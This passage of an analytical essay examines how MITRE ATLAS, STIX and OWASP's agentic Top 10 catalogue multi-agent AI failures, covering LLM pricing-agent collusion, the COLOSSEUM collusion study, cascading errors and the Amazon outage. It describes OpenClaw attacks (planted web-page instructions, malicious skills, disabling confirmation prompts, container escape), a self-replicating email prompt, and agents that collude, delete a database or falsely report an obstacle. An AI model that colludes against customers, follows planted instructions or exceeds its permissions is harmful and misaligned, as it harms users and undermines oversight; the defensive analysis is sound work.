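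Riedl looked for *synergy*, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights only if the coins match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the lamp, but seeing both tells you exactly what it will do. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the whole group:

score = *I*(group error now; group error next round) − the sum, over all agents, of *I*(agent's guess now; group error next round)

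Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and the group error is the distance between the total and the target. If the current error provides 0.8 bits of information about the next one and the ten agents provide 0.05 bits each, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A positive score means the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the agents' separate contributions added together. The test can miss real synergy because it subtracts shared information once for each agent that has it.

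A positive score could still come from coincidence or from each agent's own habits, so Riedl scrambled the records and recalculated the scores. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroyed any stable roles. The other kept each agent's sequence of guesses but shifted it in time relative to the others, which preserved the agent's habits but disrupted its timing with the group. If the real score is no higher than the scrambled ones, there is no evidence of coordination.

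In Riedl's experiment, groups given only the rules of the game showed strong synergy over time, but their members were poorly aligned. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, they took on complementary roles that served the goal. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, neither synergy nor alignment alone predicted success, and groups did better only when they had both.

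Nobody assigned the roles, although the last prompt nudged the agents to consider one another. The game was harmless, and the tests don't distinguish good coordination from bad. They show that an investigator could find coordination from a round-by-round record of what every agent did, without reading any messages. In a case involving two rival shops, the investigator would need records from both.

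### Collusion that somebody asked for

Sometimes people order the collusion. If two owners agree to fix prices and have their software carry out the deal, they intend the harm, and competition law has long dealt with such agreements. Someone can also encourage collusion by writing a prompt that instructs agents to favour one another at the expense of the rest of their team. Both cases have an attacker. In the pricing experiments, by contrast, the agents were instructed only to seek profit.

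*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared collusion with and without instructions to collude. Agents worked in teams that shared out jobs such as software repairs and were supposed to maximise a common score. Two agents, picked at random, received a private channel. In one condition their instructions stayed the same, and in the other the prompt told them that they belonged to a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. The researchers measured whether the pair did better than its teammates, and a language model graded the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

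The pair's advantage increased in 15 of 19 models with the coalition prompt and in 11 of 19 with the private channel alone. If the channel had no effect, about half of the models would still show some increase by chance. A closer comparison, using the same starting conditions with and without the channel, found no reliable gain. The average change was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

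The grades for the messages did rise reliably, by 0.51 points. But in one message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a poster-copying job and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which is ordinary good teamwork. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, did gain a measurable advantage in a longer test of 50 runs, but Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they had picked the model for its high first result. For now, the evidence that agents collude unprompted is much stronger for pricing than for teamwork.

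### What an investigator would find

An investigator with the complete records of two pricing agents from Fish and colleagues' experiment would find no malicious instructions, only a request to maximise long-run profit. As a precaution, the owners might even have asked the model whether it would lead a seller to collude with others. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 this question, and it answered no.

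The investigator wouldn't find a broken part either. After the Amazon outage, engineers could identify a race condition and fix it. Here each agent did its job well, and replacing one with a fresh copy would probably lead to high prices again. Rewording the prompt might help, but the original was a reasonable prompt for a shop owner to write.

It would also be hard to say when the harm began. Amazon could date the start of its outage to the minute, but prices can rise over many rounds without any single increase standing out. The harm is the gap between what customers paid and a competitive price that nobody charged. Researchers can calculate that price from the demand formula in a simulation, but in a real market someone has to estimate it, and the estimate determines which round, if any, counts as the first harmful one. Part of the harm also comes from price cuts that an agent considered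 but never made, which don't appear in the sales records.

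## What a MITRE ATLAS record requires

MITRE publishes ATLAS as a website and as a machine-readable data file. The file for the July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains objects, such as techniques and case studies, and links between them. Anyone who files a case has to supply both. An investigator of the pricing agents could easily describe what happened but would struggle to supply the links.

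### Objects and links

ATLAS arranges its techniques in a matrix whose columns are the tactics. Mitigations and case studies then refer to the techniques.

| Object | What its author enters | What it links to |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Name and description | Its place in the matrix |
| Technique | Name, description, kind of AI system, level of evidence | The tactic it achieves |
| Mitigation | Name and description | The technique it counters |
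| Case study | Name, summary, references, date, type, actor, target, reporter | An ordered series of techniques, each with a tactic |

MITRE's descriptions of the 16 tactics all begin with the words "The adversary is". In Reconnaissance, the first column, the adversary is trying to gather information, and in Persistence, to keep a foothold.

Techniques depend on tactics. In ATT&CK, MITRE defines a technique as "how" an adversary "achieves a tactical goal by performing an action". The ATLAS file connects techniques to tactics with a link called `achieves`. For example, Modify AI Agent Configuration achieves both Persistence and Defense Evasion, because changing an agent's settings can preserve an attacker's access and disable a safeguard.

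Each technique also has a maturity level. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release notes, defines three. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research. It is Demonstrated if it has worked on a realistic system, such as in an exercise where friendly testers play the attackers. It is Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

Mitigations in turn depend on techniques. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, describes them as measures that "counter specific techniques". Each mitigation is therefore linked to a technique, and through that technique to a tactic, which is the attacker's goal.

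A case study lists techniques in the order they were used. In one early case, fraudsters deceived a tax authority's face recognition system, and MITRE (2023) puts the losses at over $77 million. The record has eight steps. The fraudsters bought identity details and face photos on a black market (Reconnaissance). They registered accounts, bought cheap phones and obtained software that makes a still photo blink (Resource Development). Then they played the faked video to the system through a virtual camera (AI Model Access), passed as their victims (Initial Access) and sent invoices to supposed clients (Impact). Each step has a description, one technique, one tactic and a pointer to the next step.

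### The same links in STIX

MITRE also issues ATLAS in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format that security products from different companies use to exchange threat data. ThreatQuotient's *MITRE ATLAS CDF User Guide* (2025), a manual for software that imports the data, includes samples in which a technique becomes an *attack pattern* and its tactic becomes a phase in a *kill chain*, the sequence of stages in an attack. For example, the attack pattern Exfiltration via Cyber Means belongs to the phase "exfiltration". A case study becomes a report that lists its attack patterns.

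A mitigation becomes a *course of action*, and a relationship named *mitigates* joins it to an attack pattern. Here is one such chain for AI agents:

Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (course of action) → *mitigates* → Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (attack pattern) → Impact (phase)

An attacker who wants to do damage may get an agent to delete files, and a person who has to approve the deletion can stop it. Software can trace the links from the attacker's goal through the attack to the safeguard, or in reverse. A company that lets its agents act without approval could therefore look up which attacks this leaves open.

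STIX is less strict than ATLAS because it also lets a course of action mitigate a vulnerability directly, without an attack pattern in between. An ATLAS record has to involve an attacker only because ATLAS attaches its mitigations to techniques.

### What the format does well

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. It can run commands, send messages and install "skills", which are add-ons shared by other users. Between 25 January and 3 February 2026, security researchers showed four ways to abuse or take over such an assistant. All four had records in ATLAS by 6 February, and on 9 February MITRE (2026) published an investigation that compared them.

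- Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read the passwords stored there and got an agent to run commands.
- O'Reilly also published a skill with a hidden malicious instruction. Its download count passed 4,000 within an hour with the help of flaws in the registry, though the ATLAS record counts only 16 users who ran it in the first eight hours.
- The company DepthFirst took over a computer after its user had clicked a single link.
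- The company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. An agent that read the page ran a script, and the script planted further instructions that let the attacker keep sending commands.

The one-click attack took milliseconds, but MITRE's table of techniques has an entry for each of its main parts.

| What happened | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The victim clicked a link, and a script stole the token that gives access to the agent | User Execution: Malicious Link | Execution |
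| The script changed the agent's settings so that it no longer asked the user for confirmation | Modify AI Agent Configuration | Defense Evasion |
| The agent's commands left their sealed-off container and ran on the computer itself | Escape to Host | Privilege Escalation |

MITRE listed the mitigations for all three techniques as still under investigation. Even this shows defenders where nobody had a recommended answer yet. Hidden instructions in web pages already had two mitigations: filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and restricting the tools an agent may use while it handles untrusted data.

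Shared names also let MITRE compare the four attacks. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes this as a search for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on repeatedly. The common ones were planted instructions, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its settings. A defender who blocks one of these obstructs several attacks at once. The overlap would have been much harder to notice in four separate blog posts, each with its own vocabulary.

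MITRE's table also has a column for OpenClaw's vulnerabilities, and some of its entries barely involve an attacker. For example, the agent needs no approval for destructive operations, and it stores web pages, its user's commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. An agent like this could delete the wrong files because it misread one of its own old notes. Requiring approval would help as much then as it would against an intruder. But the table lists both the vulnerability and the mitigation under an attack technique, so a defender finds them by asking what an attacker might do.

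### Filing the Amazon outage

In Amazon's October 2025 outage, one Enactor program overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another Enactor's clean-up then deleted the old plan, along with all of the database's addresses. The Enactors were not AI systems, and MITRE could reject the case for that reason alone. To test ATLAS's format rather than its scope, we can suppose that AI agents had done the same jobs and taken the same actions.

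| Field | Possible entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name, summary, references | Loss of DynamoDB's addresses in Northern Virginia, with Amazon's own account | Filled |
| Date | 19 October 2025 | Filled |
| Type | Incident | Filled |
| Reporter | AWS | Filled |
| Target | DynamoDB | Filled, though nobody aimed at it |
| Actor | | Only with an invented attacker |
| Description and order of steps | From the outdated check to the deletion | Filled |
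| Technique for each step | | Only with an invented attacker |
| Tactic for each step | | Only with an invented attacker |
| Maturity of the technique | | Empty |
| Mitigation | Never delete a plan that is in force | Filled |
| Link from mitigation to technique | | Empty |

The actor field is harder to fill in than the common entry "Unknown" suggests. That entry appears in the ATLAS records of a poisoned software package for PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, and of a campaign that used stolen passwords to run other people's language models. In both cases somebody carried out the attack, but investigators couldn't establish who. If Amazon's record also listed "Unknown", readers would conclude that the company had been attacked and hadn't caught the culprit.

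The steps are fairly easy to record. A step can point to more than one successor, so the record could include the actions of both Enactors until they collided. A step has no field for when it happened, which is awkward for a failure that depended entirely on timing, but the author could put the times in the descriptions.

Each step also needs a tactic. The slow Enactor wrote its old plan to keep the addresses up to date, and none of the 16 tactics resembles that goal. In the last step, the clean-up destroyed data that the service needed, which seems to match the technique Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. But that technique serves the tactic Impact, so whoever chose it would be claiming that somebody wanted the data gone.

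Although the outage happened on a large scale, its maturity can't be Realized because no threat actor used it, and it doesn't qualify for any other maturity level. If an engineer later reproduced the collision in a laboratory as an attack, the reproduction would count as Feasible or perhaps Demonstrated.

The remedy in the table is sound. If the clean-up had refused to delete a plan still in force, DynamoDB's main entry would have kept old addresses, some of which might have failed, instead of being left empty. An author could describe this mitigation in two sentences. In ATLAS, however, it would have no technique to counter, and in STIX the *mitigates* relationship would have no attack pattern as its target. Defenders who searched the catalogue by tactic or technique, as it is designed to be searched, would never find it.

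Suppose an intruder had slowed one Enactor on purpose and waited for the other to overtake it. The record would then be complete, with the intruder as the actor, Impact as the tactic, some form of denial of service as the technique, and the rule about plans in force as its mitigation. The programs, the flaw and the remedy are the same in both versions, which differ only in the intruder's intention.

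### The nearest fits

Impact is the closest of the tactics. It covers an adversary who is trying to "manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in, or destroy" AI systems and data. Amazon's outage had matching effects, since it interrupted services and probably eroded some confidence, but it doesn't fit the definition because no one was trying to cause them.

ATLAS lists denial of service as a technique under Impact, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable, often by overloading it. In one case study, a tester targeted MathGPT, a website that turned mathematics questions into code and ran it. The tester got it to run code that amounted to a denial-of-service attack and could have brought the site down. Amazon's management program also stopped making progress under a load it couldn't clear, but that load consisted of the program's own attempts to renew leases.

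ATLAS includes a record of a disruption at another cloud provider, titled "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption". In the sample that ThreatQuotient prints, Microsoft's own testers acted "with the intention of disrupting its service". *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the training company CyberDefenders, explains how they did it. The testers queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy of it. They looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, then used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. This record and Amazon's both describe a disrupted cloud service, but only Microsoft's includes an intention to disrupt it.

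External Harms, another technique under Impact, is the most promising entry for the pricing agents. It covers losses outside the AI system, including harm to users and the general public, so it could include customers who pay too much. But the definition in MITRE's *External Harms* starts with adversaries who "abuse their access to a victim system". A shopkeeper who runs a pricing agent is authorized to use it, and the agent is not a victim. MITRE's *User Harm*, which defines one of the sub-techniques, likewise refers to "individual victims of the attack".

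A commercial motive does not rule out treating the shopkeeper as the adversary. In a case that Anthropic reported, MITRE lists the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax as actors because they used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of Anthropic's model Claude. But those companies deliberately targeted a rival's system, while the shopkeepers in the pricing experiments asked their own agents to earn money and did nothing to anyone else's.

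ATLAS also includes a case that resembles a cascade, called Morris II, in which researchers wrote an email containing an instruction that copies itself. An AI email assistant stores the message, retrieves it while drafting a later reply and includes the instruction in that reply, which infects the next assistant. An accidental error could spread through mostly similar steps, for example if one assistant got a delivery date wrong and others kept quoting it. But the ATLAS record depends on the first step, in which somebody sends a malicious email.

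### Does any case study lack an attacker?

MITRE numbers its case studies from 0, and the July 2026 release goes up to 67. All 57 records from number 11 onwards have an entry in the actor field, though in some the entry is just "Unknown". Forty-three of these 57 records are exercises, in which researchers or testers play the attacker, and 14 are real incidents. The actor is unknown in eight of the incidents. MITRE names an actor in the other six, such as the Russian hacking group APT28 or a GitHub user who planted a destructive prompt in an Amazon coding tool. All four OpenClaw cases are exercises.

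The older records, including the tax fraud, the Azure disruption and Tay, follow the same pattern. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its users, and in 2016 a coordinated group sent it abusive messages.

Number 22, ChatGPT Package Hallucination, comes closest to being an exception. Programmers often ask a language model which software package to install, and the model sometimes invents a name. This fault involves no attacker, and on its own it mostly wastes the programmer's time. But the model may invent the same name for many people, so an attacker could publish malware under that name and wait for someone to install it. MITRE lists the actors as Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security, security companies whose researchers examined this possibility. Without an attacker, the model would still give bad advice but nobody would install malware, so the harm the record describes needs an attacker.

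The case suggests that an accident can get into ATLAS only if someone shows that an attacker could exploit the same fault. A tester who slowed an Enactor on purpose could submit the result as an exercise and fill in every field. Defenders would gain a useful record, and the mitigation would then have a technique to attach to. But the record would describe the tester's attack, with the real outage perhaps among the references. It would also encourage defenders to look for tampering, when an ordinary delay is enough to cause the failure.

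Some accidents can't take this route. For example, two pricing agents can settle on high prices because both are seeking profit. A tester could hack one of them and force its price up, but that would be a different event with a different remedy.

### More agents, same assumption

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since the autumn of 2025. MITRE (2021) gives the counts at launch, when 14 of the 16 tactics came directly from ATT&CK, and MITRE's update notes give the counts for September 2025. Two training companies give counts for the May 2026 release. CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques, and EC-Council counts 35 mitigations.

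| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

In eight months, the number of techniques rose by about half and the number of case studies by almost three quarters. MITRE added another 11 case studies in June and July 2026, which brought the total to 68. It now issues a release every month, so any count is soon out of date.

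Much of the new material concerns agents. The September 2025 release introduced 15 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them developed with the security company Zenity. They include poisoning an agent's memory, finding out which tools it has, collecting passwords from its settings, and using its tools to steal data. In October 2025 MITRE added Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one part of a system to another. In its description of the tactic, MITRE notes that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

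MITRE renamed the technique LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation. The new name describes something agents routinely do for their users rather than a break-in. MITRE lists it only because intruders use it too, as with `ipconfig` in ATT&CK. The technique must still achieve one of three tactics, Execution, Privilege Escalation or Lateral Movement, and an agent that uses its tools to book a restaurant table achieves none of them.

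So the additions enlarge the list without changing the criteria for inclusion. Agents appear in them as targets or instruments, not as parties whose legitimate goals might conflict. Each of the 11 newest case studies names an attacker or a researcher playing one.

The newer ATLAS mitigations are useful beyond the attack techniques they counter. MITRE recommends separating an agent's components, limiting its permissions and logging what it does. Good logs help to trace an intruder, and they would also give an investigator the round-by-round record needed to test whether agents were coordinating. A company that follows ATLAS closely may therefore be better prepared for some accidents, even if it didn't plan for them.

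### A catalogue of adversaries

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, and Cunningham and Dotter present it as a knowledge base of "adversary tactics, techniques, and mitigations". Amazon's outage involved no adversary, so leaving it out is correct by that standard, and it would be unfair to call the empty fields a defect.

Requiring an attacker also makes the catalogue more useful for its purpose. Cunningham and Dotter describe work on playbooks that let defenders imitate attacks on AI systems, starting with malicious instructions to a company's chatbot. To imitate an attacker, a team has to know what the attacker wants and how attackers usually pursue it, which ATLAS records as tactics and techniques. If ATLAS included accidents, its users would have to filter them out before planning an exercise or predicting an intruder's next step.

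The ATLAS matrix does not cover everything that can go wrong, and expecting it to causes problems. The OpenClaw community's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a security document organised around the matrix, is accurately titled because it sets out to cover "adversarial threats" to the platform. It could cover all 16 tactics without including a case where two OpenClaw assistants reserve every table in town on the same evening.

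## How OWASP's lists treat faults that spread between agents

ATLAS can include a remedy only if it counters an attack. Another widely used catalogue for AI agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, is less strict. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community best known for its list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. OWASP released the agent list in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists, as a starting point for people who build or defend agents (OWASP, 2025). One of its ten entries, ASI08, covers errors that spread from agent to agent, including errors not caused by an attacker.

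### What goes into an entry

Contributors started from a blank form, which is still in the editing history of OWASP's *Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, a draft of another entry. It has fields for a description of the vulnerability, common examples, steps that prevent it, and example attack scenarios. Only the scenarios need an attacker, since that field is for describing how "an attacker could potentially exploit this vulnerability".

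| | ATLAS technique | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One method of attack | A broad class of risk |
| Attacker's goal | Required, as a link to a tactic | No field |
| Mitigations | Separate records, each linked to a technique | Listed inside the entry |
| Number | About 101 in May 2026, and growing | Ten |

Amazon's engineers could add their lesson about never deleting a plan that is in force to the prevention steps of an OWASP entry without first naming an attack. But software can't trace links through prose as it can through ATLAS. A harm may also be missing from a top ten simply because the contributors thought it less urgent than the ten they chose, so its absence is weaker evidence about the format than an empty field in ATLAS.

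The list is still about security. OWASP's press release (2025) says the threats it highlights "showcase how attackers can subvert agent capabilities". *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), by the list's co-lead, defines each of the ten entries in a sentence. Three of these definitions mention attackers or adversaries, and several others involve poisoned or impersonated components. Only the definition of ASI08 treats ordinary faults and malicious acts equally: "A single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents".

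### Genuine messages with wrong contents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of documented agent failures, applies ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, when a message between agents is "injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted, or altered". This is narrower than the category's title might suggest, since it doesn't include most failures between agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of an attacker who copies the descriptor a real agent uses to introduce itself, then registers a fake agent with it. The other agents accept the fake agent and send it messages, which the attacker reads or changes.

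None of this happened in the legal task, where the lead agent never contacted the colleague who had the expert's report, so there was no message to intercept. Nor did it happen when an agent wrongly told its team that it couldn't reach the web. That message came from the real agent and arrived unaltered. A digital signature would have confirmed the sender and that the text was unchanged, but it wouldn't have corrected the false claim.

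Sotiropoulos's definition of ASI07 could cover some faults that no attacker caused. Besides weak encryption and authentication, it mentions a lack of "semantic validation", or checking whether a message makes sense, which could catch accidental errors. However, the consequences it lists are all attacks: tampering, replay and manipulation of an agent's goals.

### An innocent first fault

The early drafts of ASI08 cover accidents as well as attacks. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI* (Henderson and Nagpal, 2025) describes a cascade as a single error that passes from one agent to another and grows into system-wide harm. The error can be "a hallucination, malicious input, corrupted tool, or compromised memory". A hallucination is a falsehood that a language model produces by itself, so a cascade that starts with one needs no attacker.

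In the first example, a planning agent hallucinates that the finance department has approved mass refunds. Another agent carries out its plans without checking them and pays thousands of customers. In a later example, an agent invents an instruction and gets a maintenance agent to restart services unnecessarily. Agents that depend on those services then receive misleading status reports, act on them, and make the outage worse.

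Henderson finished the first version on 20 September 2025, and revisions soon gave more attention to accidental failures. In one example, attackers originally planted false content in an agent's memory. The revised draft describes the memory only as "corrupted", although it still mentions an injection a few lines later. The revisions replaced a remark about unpredictable "attack surfaces" with one about missteps that spread "even when no outside component was originally compromised". Henderson and Nagpal also added monitoring for slow declines in the quality of an agent's decisions, which can start a cascade without a direct attack.

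The scenarios are another matter. All five begin with an attacker, but an accident could start most of the same chains.

| Setting | What the attacker does | What follows | A possible innocent start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Hides instructions in a news feed | Agents raise risk limits and make larger trades | An agent misreads a headline |
| Hospital network | Plants a malicious update in a drug database | Wrong treatment rules spread between hospitals | Someone enters the wrong data |
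| Cloud services | Exploits a flaw in a forecasting tool | Agents buy too much capacity and open a back door | A bad forecast, though it would hardly open a back door |
| Security centre | Gets hold of shared login details | Agents disable protections and delete logs | Unlikely |
| Factory | Hides instructions in inspection reports | Agents ship defective goods and reject good ones | A faulty sensor produces wrong reports |

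In the trading scenario, the compliance agent detects no violation because every agent stays within limits that another agent has already raised. It would miss an unintentional error for the same reason. The draft's refund example would have made a good sixth scenario, but the blank form called for attackers, which is probably why all five scenarios have one.

Henderson and Nagpal also list related entries in other catalogues. They chose direct and indirect prompt injection, denial of service, and exfiltration (the theft of data) from ATLAS, but none of these describes the mistaken refunds. Their references to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses, are more useful for accidents. They include uncontrolled resource consumption, which fairly describes the overloaded lease program in Amazon's outage. Henderson and Nagpal also refer to OWASP's earlier list for language models. Its misinformation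 entry covers false but credible output that misleads people, whether or not an attacker is involved.

### From the draft to the published entry

The draft listed several acceptable origins for a cascade, but the published entry, ASI08, makes the origin irrelevant. As quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, it "focuses on the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". *The Agent Incident Registry* likewise requires only that a fault spread beyond its origin, whether across agents, sessions, workflows or a whole fleet.

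OWASP also seems to have broadened its examples. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08*, a summary by a company that sells protection for agents, includes feedback loops in which agents rely on one another's outputs. Its scenarios still include the trading firm and the hospitals, and add loops between programs that repair faults automatically. SC Media, a security news site, mentions symptoms such as faults spreading rapidly or from one customer's systems to another's. Defenders can watch for these symptoms before anyone knows whether the cause was an attack or a mistake.

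Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI08 with a false alarm. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for the start of a coordinated attack, because of a hallucination or a planted alert. Defence agents act on the alarm by shutting down services or cutting off parts of the network, so the organisation causes its own outage in response to an attack that isn't happening. The same slide still attributes cascades to attackers planting false content in an agent's memory, but this explanation repeats the slide on memory poisoning almost word for word, so it may be a copying slip.

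Some of the older wording remains in OWASP's companion documents. Adversa AI reports that OWASP links ASI08 to two threats in its general taxonomy, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*. One is called "Cascading Hallucination Attacks", although a hallucination can be a model's own mistake. The other concerns actions that nobody can trace to an agent, which are as much of a problem after an accident as after an attack. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reviews OWASP's five agent documents, including its guide to threat modelling, and finds their coverage strongest on memory poisoning, the supply chain, secure communication and approval procedures. All but the last mainly concern defence against intruders.

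ASI08 is still a real change because it gives accidental cascades an OWASP entry. In 2024, Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* had observed that accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. There is less evidence of how often such cascades happen. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario describe the ten risks as the lived experience of early users, but they name no real incident for ASI07 or ASI08.

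### A cascade in which every agent does its job

Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from a software security company, works through an invented case in which four agents manage a company's cloud servers.

1. An update to a billing service introduces an error in its units. Servers that are 30% to 80% busy now appear to be 3% to 8% busy.
2. The planning agent concludes that the company has far too many servers, saves this conclusion in its memory and proposes cuts.
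3. A rule approves the cuts automatically because they count as a low-risk improvement in efficiency. No person reads the plan.
4. The deployment agent switches off servers in several regions. The security agent finds no broken policy.
5. The monitoring agent reports fewer alerts and lower costs. In fact, the system is dropping requests before they reach the services that would have raised an alert.
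6. The planning agent records a success and makes further cuts. Hours later, customers' applications start to fail.

The initial fault was in the billing data, outside all four agents. The case fits ASI08 well, and an investigator could fill in every part of the OWASP form except the attack scenario. An intruder who altered the same figures would have caused the same chain of events.

Snyk stresses that repairing the servers isn't enough, because the planning agent's memory still records the cuts as a success and the agent may propose them again. It somewhat overstates the contrast with traditional systems, where it says restoring the infrastructure also removes the bad state. Amazon's engineers still had to clear a queue of failed lease renewals after they restored DynamoDB's addresses. Such a queue is easier to identify than a false memory, though, because the memory may look like any other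 useful fact.

### Which mitigations need an intruder?

The revised draft of ASI08 has ten mitigations, most of which are as useful against mistakes as against attacks. One is the *circuit breaker*, which cuts the connection between agents when something looks wrong.

| Mitigation | Does it stop an innocent error? |
|---|---|
| Check an agent's output before another agent uses it | Yes |
| Limit the rate of actions and pause agents when activity looks suspicious | Yes |
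| Put circuit breakers at each handover and test them with deliberate faults | Yes |
| Have a separate program check plans before anyone executes them | Yes, if a policy covers the error |
| Make agents reject incoherent or out-of-range data | Yes, if the error looks odd enough |
| Require a second agent to approve critical decisions | Yes, unless it makes the same mistake |
| Watch for unusual behaviour and gradual drift | Yes |
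| Set boundaries between agents | Partly: limited permissions contain an error, but authentication doesn't |
| Protect agents' memory | Partly: restoring an older version removes an error, but write protection mainly stops tampering |
| Grant access to tools one use at a time | Partly: it limits a mistaken agent's reach, but mainly denies an intruder lasting access |

By this count, seven of the ten work whatever the cause. The other three work only partly without an intruder, because some of their components only help against one.

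Suppose the planning agent in the refund example invents approval for 5,000 refunds of $40 each. Authentication confirms that the order came from the real planning agent. If each refund needs a new one-time credential, the paying agent requests 5,000 of them. Both measures work as intended, and the company loses $200,000. A rule that pauses the agent after 100 refunds would limit the loss to $4,000. Checking for the approval in the finance department's records could prevent any loss.

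An imperfect check can stop a cascade if it keeps each error from causing, on average, one or more new errors. If every agent passes its output to three others, and each of them repeats any error it receives, one error becomes three, then nine, and produces 243 faulty outputs at the fifth handover. If a check catches half of the faulty outputs, each error still leads to 1.5 new ones on average, and the cascade keeps growing. If it catches three quarters, the average falls to 0.75, and the cascade tends to die out.

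The arithmetic holds only if the checks fail independently, and they may not. In Snyk's case, 3% is a possible figure for a server's workload, so a program that rejects out-of-range data would accept it. A second planning agent that read the same billing data would probably approve the cuts. Snyk therefore recommends two measures, neither of which depends on there being an attacker. The first is a separate agent that only compares the other agents' claims, for instance by checking the planner's 3% against the traffic the monitoring agent measured. The second is an alarm for signals that stop arriving, since missing signals were the symptom in this case.

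### Loops without a first fault

ASI08 doesn't require an attacker, but it does require a first fault, and some harmful loops have none. Adversa AI describes an imaginary company with two agents that don't know about each other. One raises prices when stock is low, and the other orders less stock when prices are high because it assumes demand has fallen.

The pricing agent misreads a stock of 1,100 units as 1,000 and raises the price from $100 to $103. The other agent then cuts its orders by 5%. Stock does then run low, so the price rises to $108 and orders fall again. After ten cycles the price is $298 and orders have dropped by 76%. The price increases must get larger, since ten rises of 3% would bring the price only to about $134.

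The misreading is the single fault that ASI08 requires, but the spiral could happen without it. A busy weekend could also reduce the stock, and both agents would then be responding to accurate figures. Likewise, neither bookseller's program had misread anything before the price of the book about flies reached $23 million. "Feedback-loop amplification", one of the patterns that PointGuard AI lists, describes that case well. An investigator could file it under ASI08 by calling the combination of the two pricing rules the fault. But such a fault doesn't begin in one agent and spread to another, because it exists only when the two rules interact.

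The delivery robots in the corridor fit ASI08 even less well. Adversa AI does include deadlock, in which agents wait for each other indefinitely, among its patterns of cascading failure. But when two robots block each other, the harm may not spread beyond them. If they hold up a line of other robots, the jam is a cascade, though ASI08 describes the jam better than the clash that caused it.

### Price collusion

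The language-model agents in the pricing experiments are a harder test, because none of them passed on a false statement or had to make a mistake. The owner had asked for profit, so a high price was a sensible thing to try, although someone could call the first one a fault.

Most of the ASI08 mitigations would not stop such prices. A limit set at the monopoly price wouldn't stop the GPT-5.2 agents, whose average price was below it. Rate limits don't help when prices rise slowly. The draft recommends checking that an agent's output agrees with its goal, but these prices would pass because they serve that goal. A second agent with the same goal might even veto a price cut. Monitoring for drift is more likely to work, if someone recorded the prices while the sellers were still competing. Even then, the owner may welcome the drift because it raises profits.

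ASI10, Rogue Agents, looks more promising because Sotiropoulos's definition includes agents that "collude". Snyk's *Rogue agents* adds that a rogue agent's actions can each look reasonable, with the danger only in the pattern. This closely describes the pricing agents. ASI10 also doesn't require an intrusion. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, the entry concerns how an agent behaves after it departs from its purpose, whatever the cause. Sotiropoulos's example is a coding agent that invented a maintenance task and then deleted a company's database.

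But the pricing agents weren't rogue, because they didn't depart from their purpose. Sotiropoulos describes rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats", which suggests that they work against the organisation that runs them. Colluding pricing agents work for that organisation and harm its customers.

If an owner added a ban on collusion to the prompt, an agent that colluded anyway would be disobeying its instructions, and an investigator could reasonably call it rogue. In the Cournot experiment, such a ban made no reliable difference to what the agents did. Two pairs of shops could therefore charge their customers identical prices, but ASI10 would arguably apply only to the pair whose owners had banned collusion.

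## What AI incident databases record and what they leave out

An AI incident database records events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its editors start from the harm and ask about causes afterwards, so people can file a case without naming an attacker's tactic or deciding whether an agent had gone rogue. Many harms from interactions between benign agents therefore qualify. But the forms record who and what was involved much better than how the agents affected one another.

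### Starting from the harm

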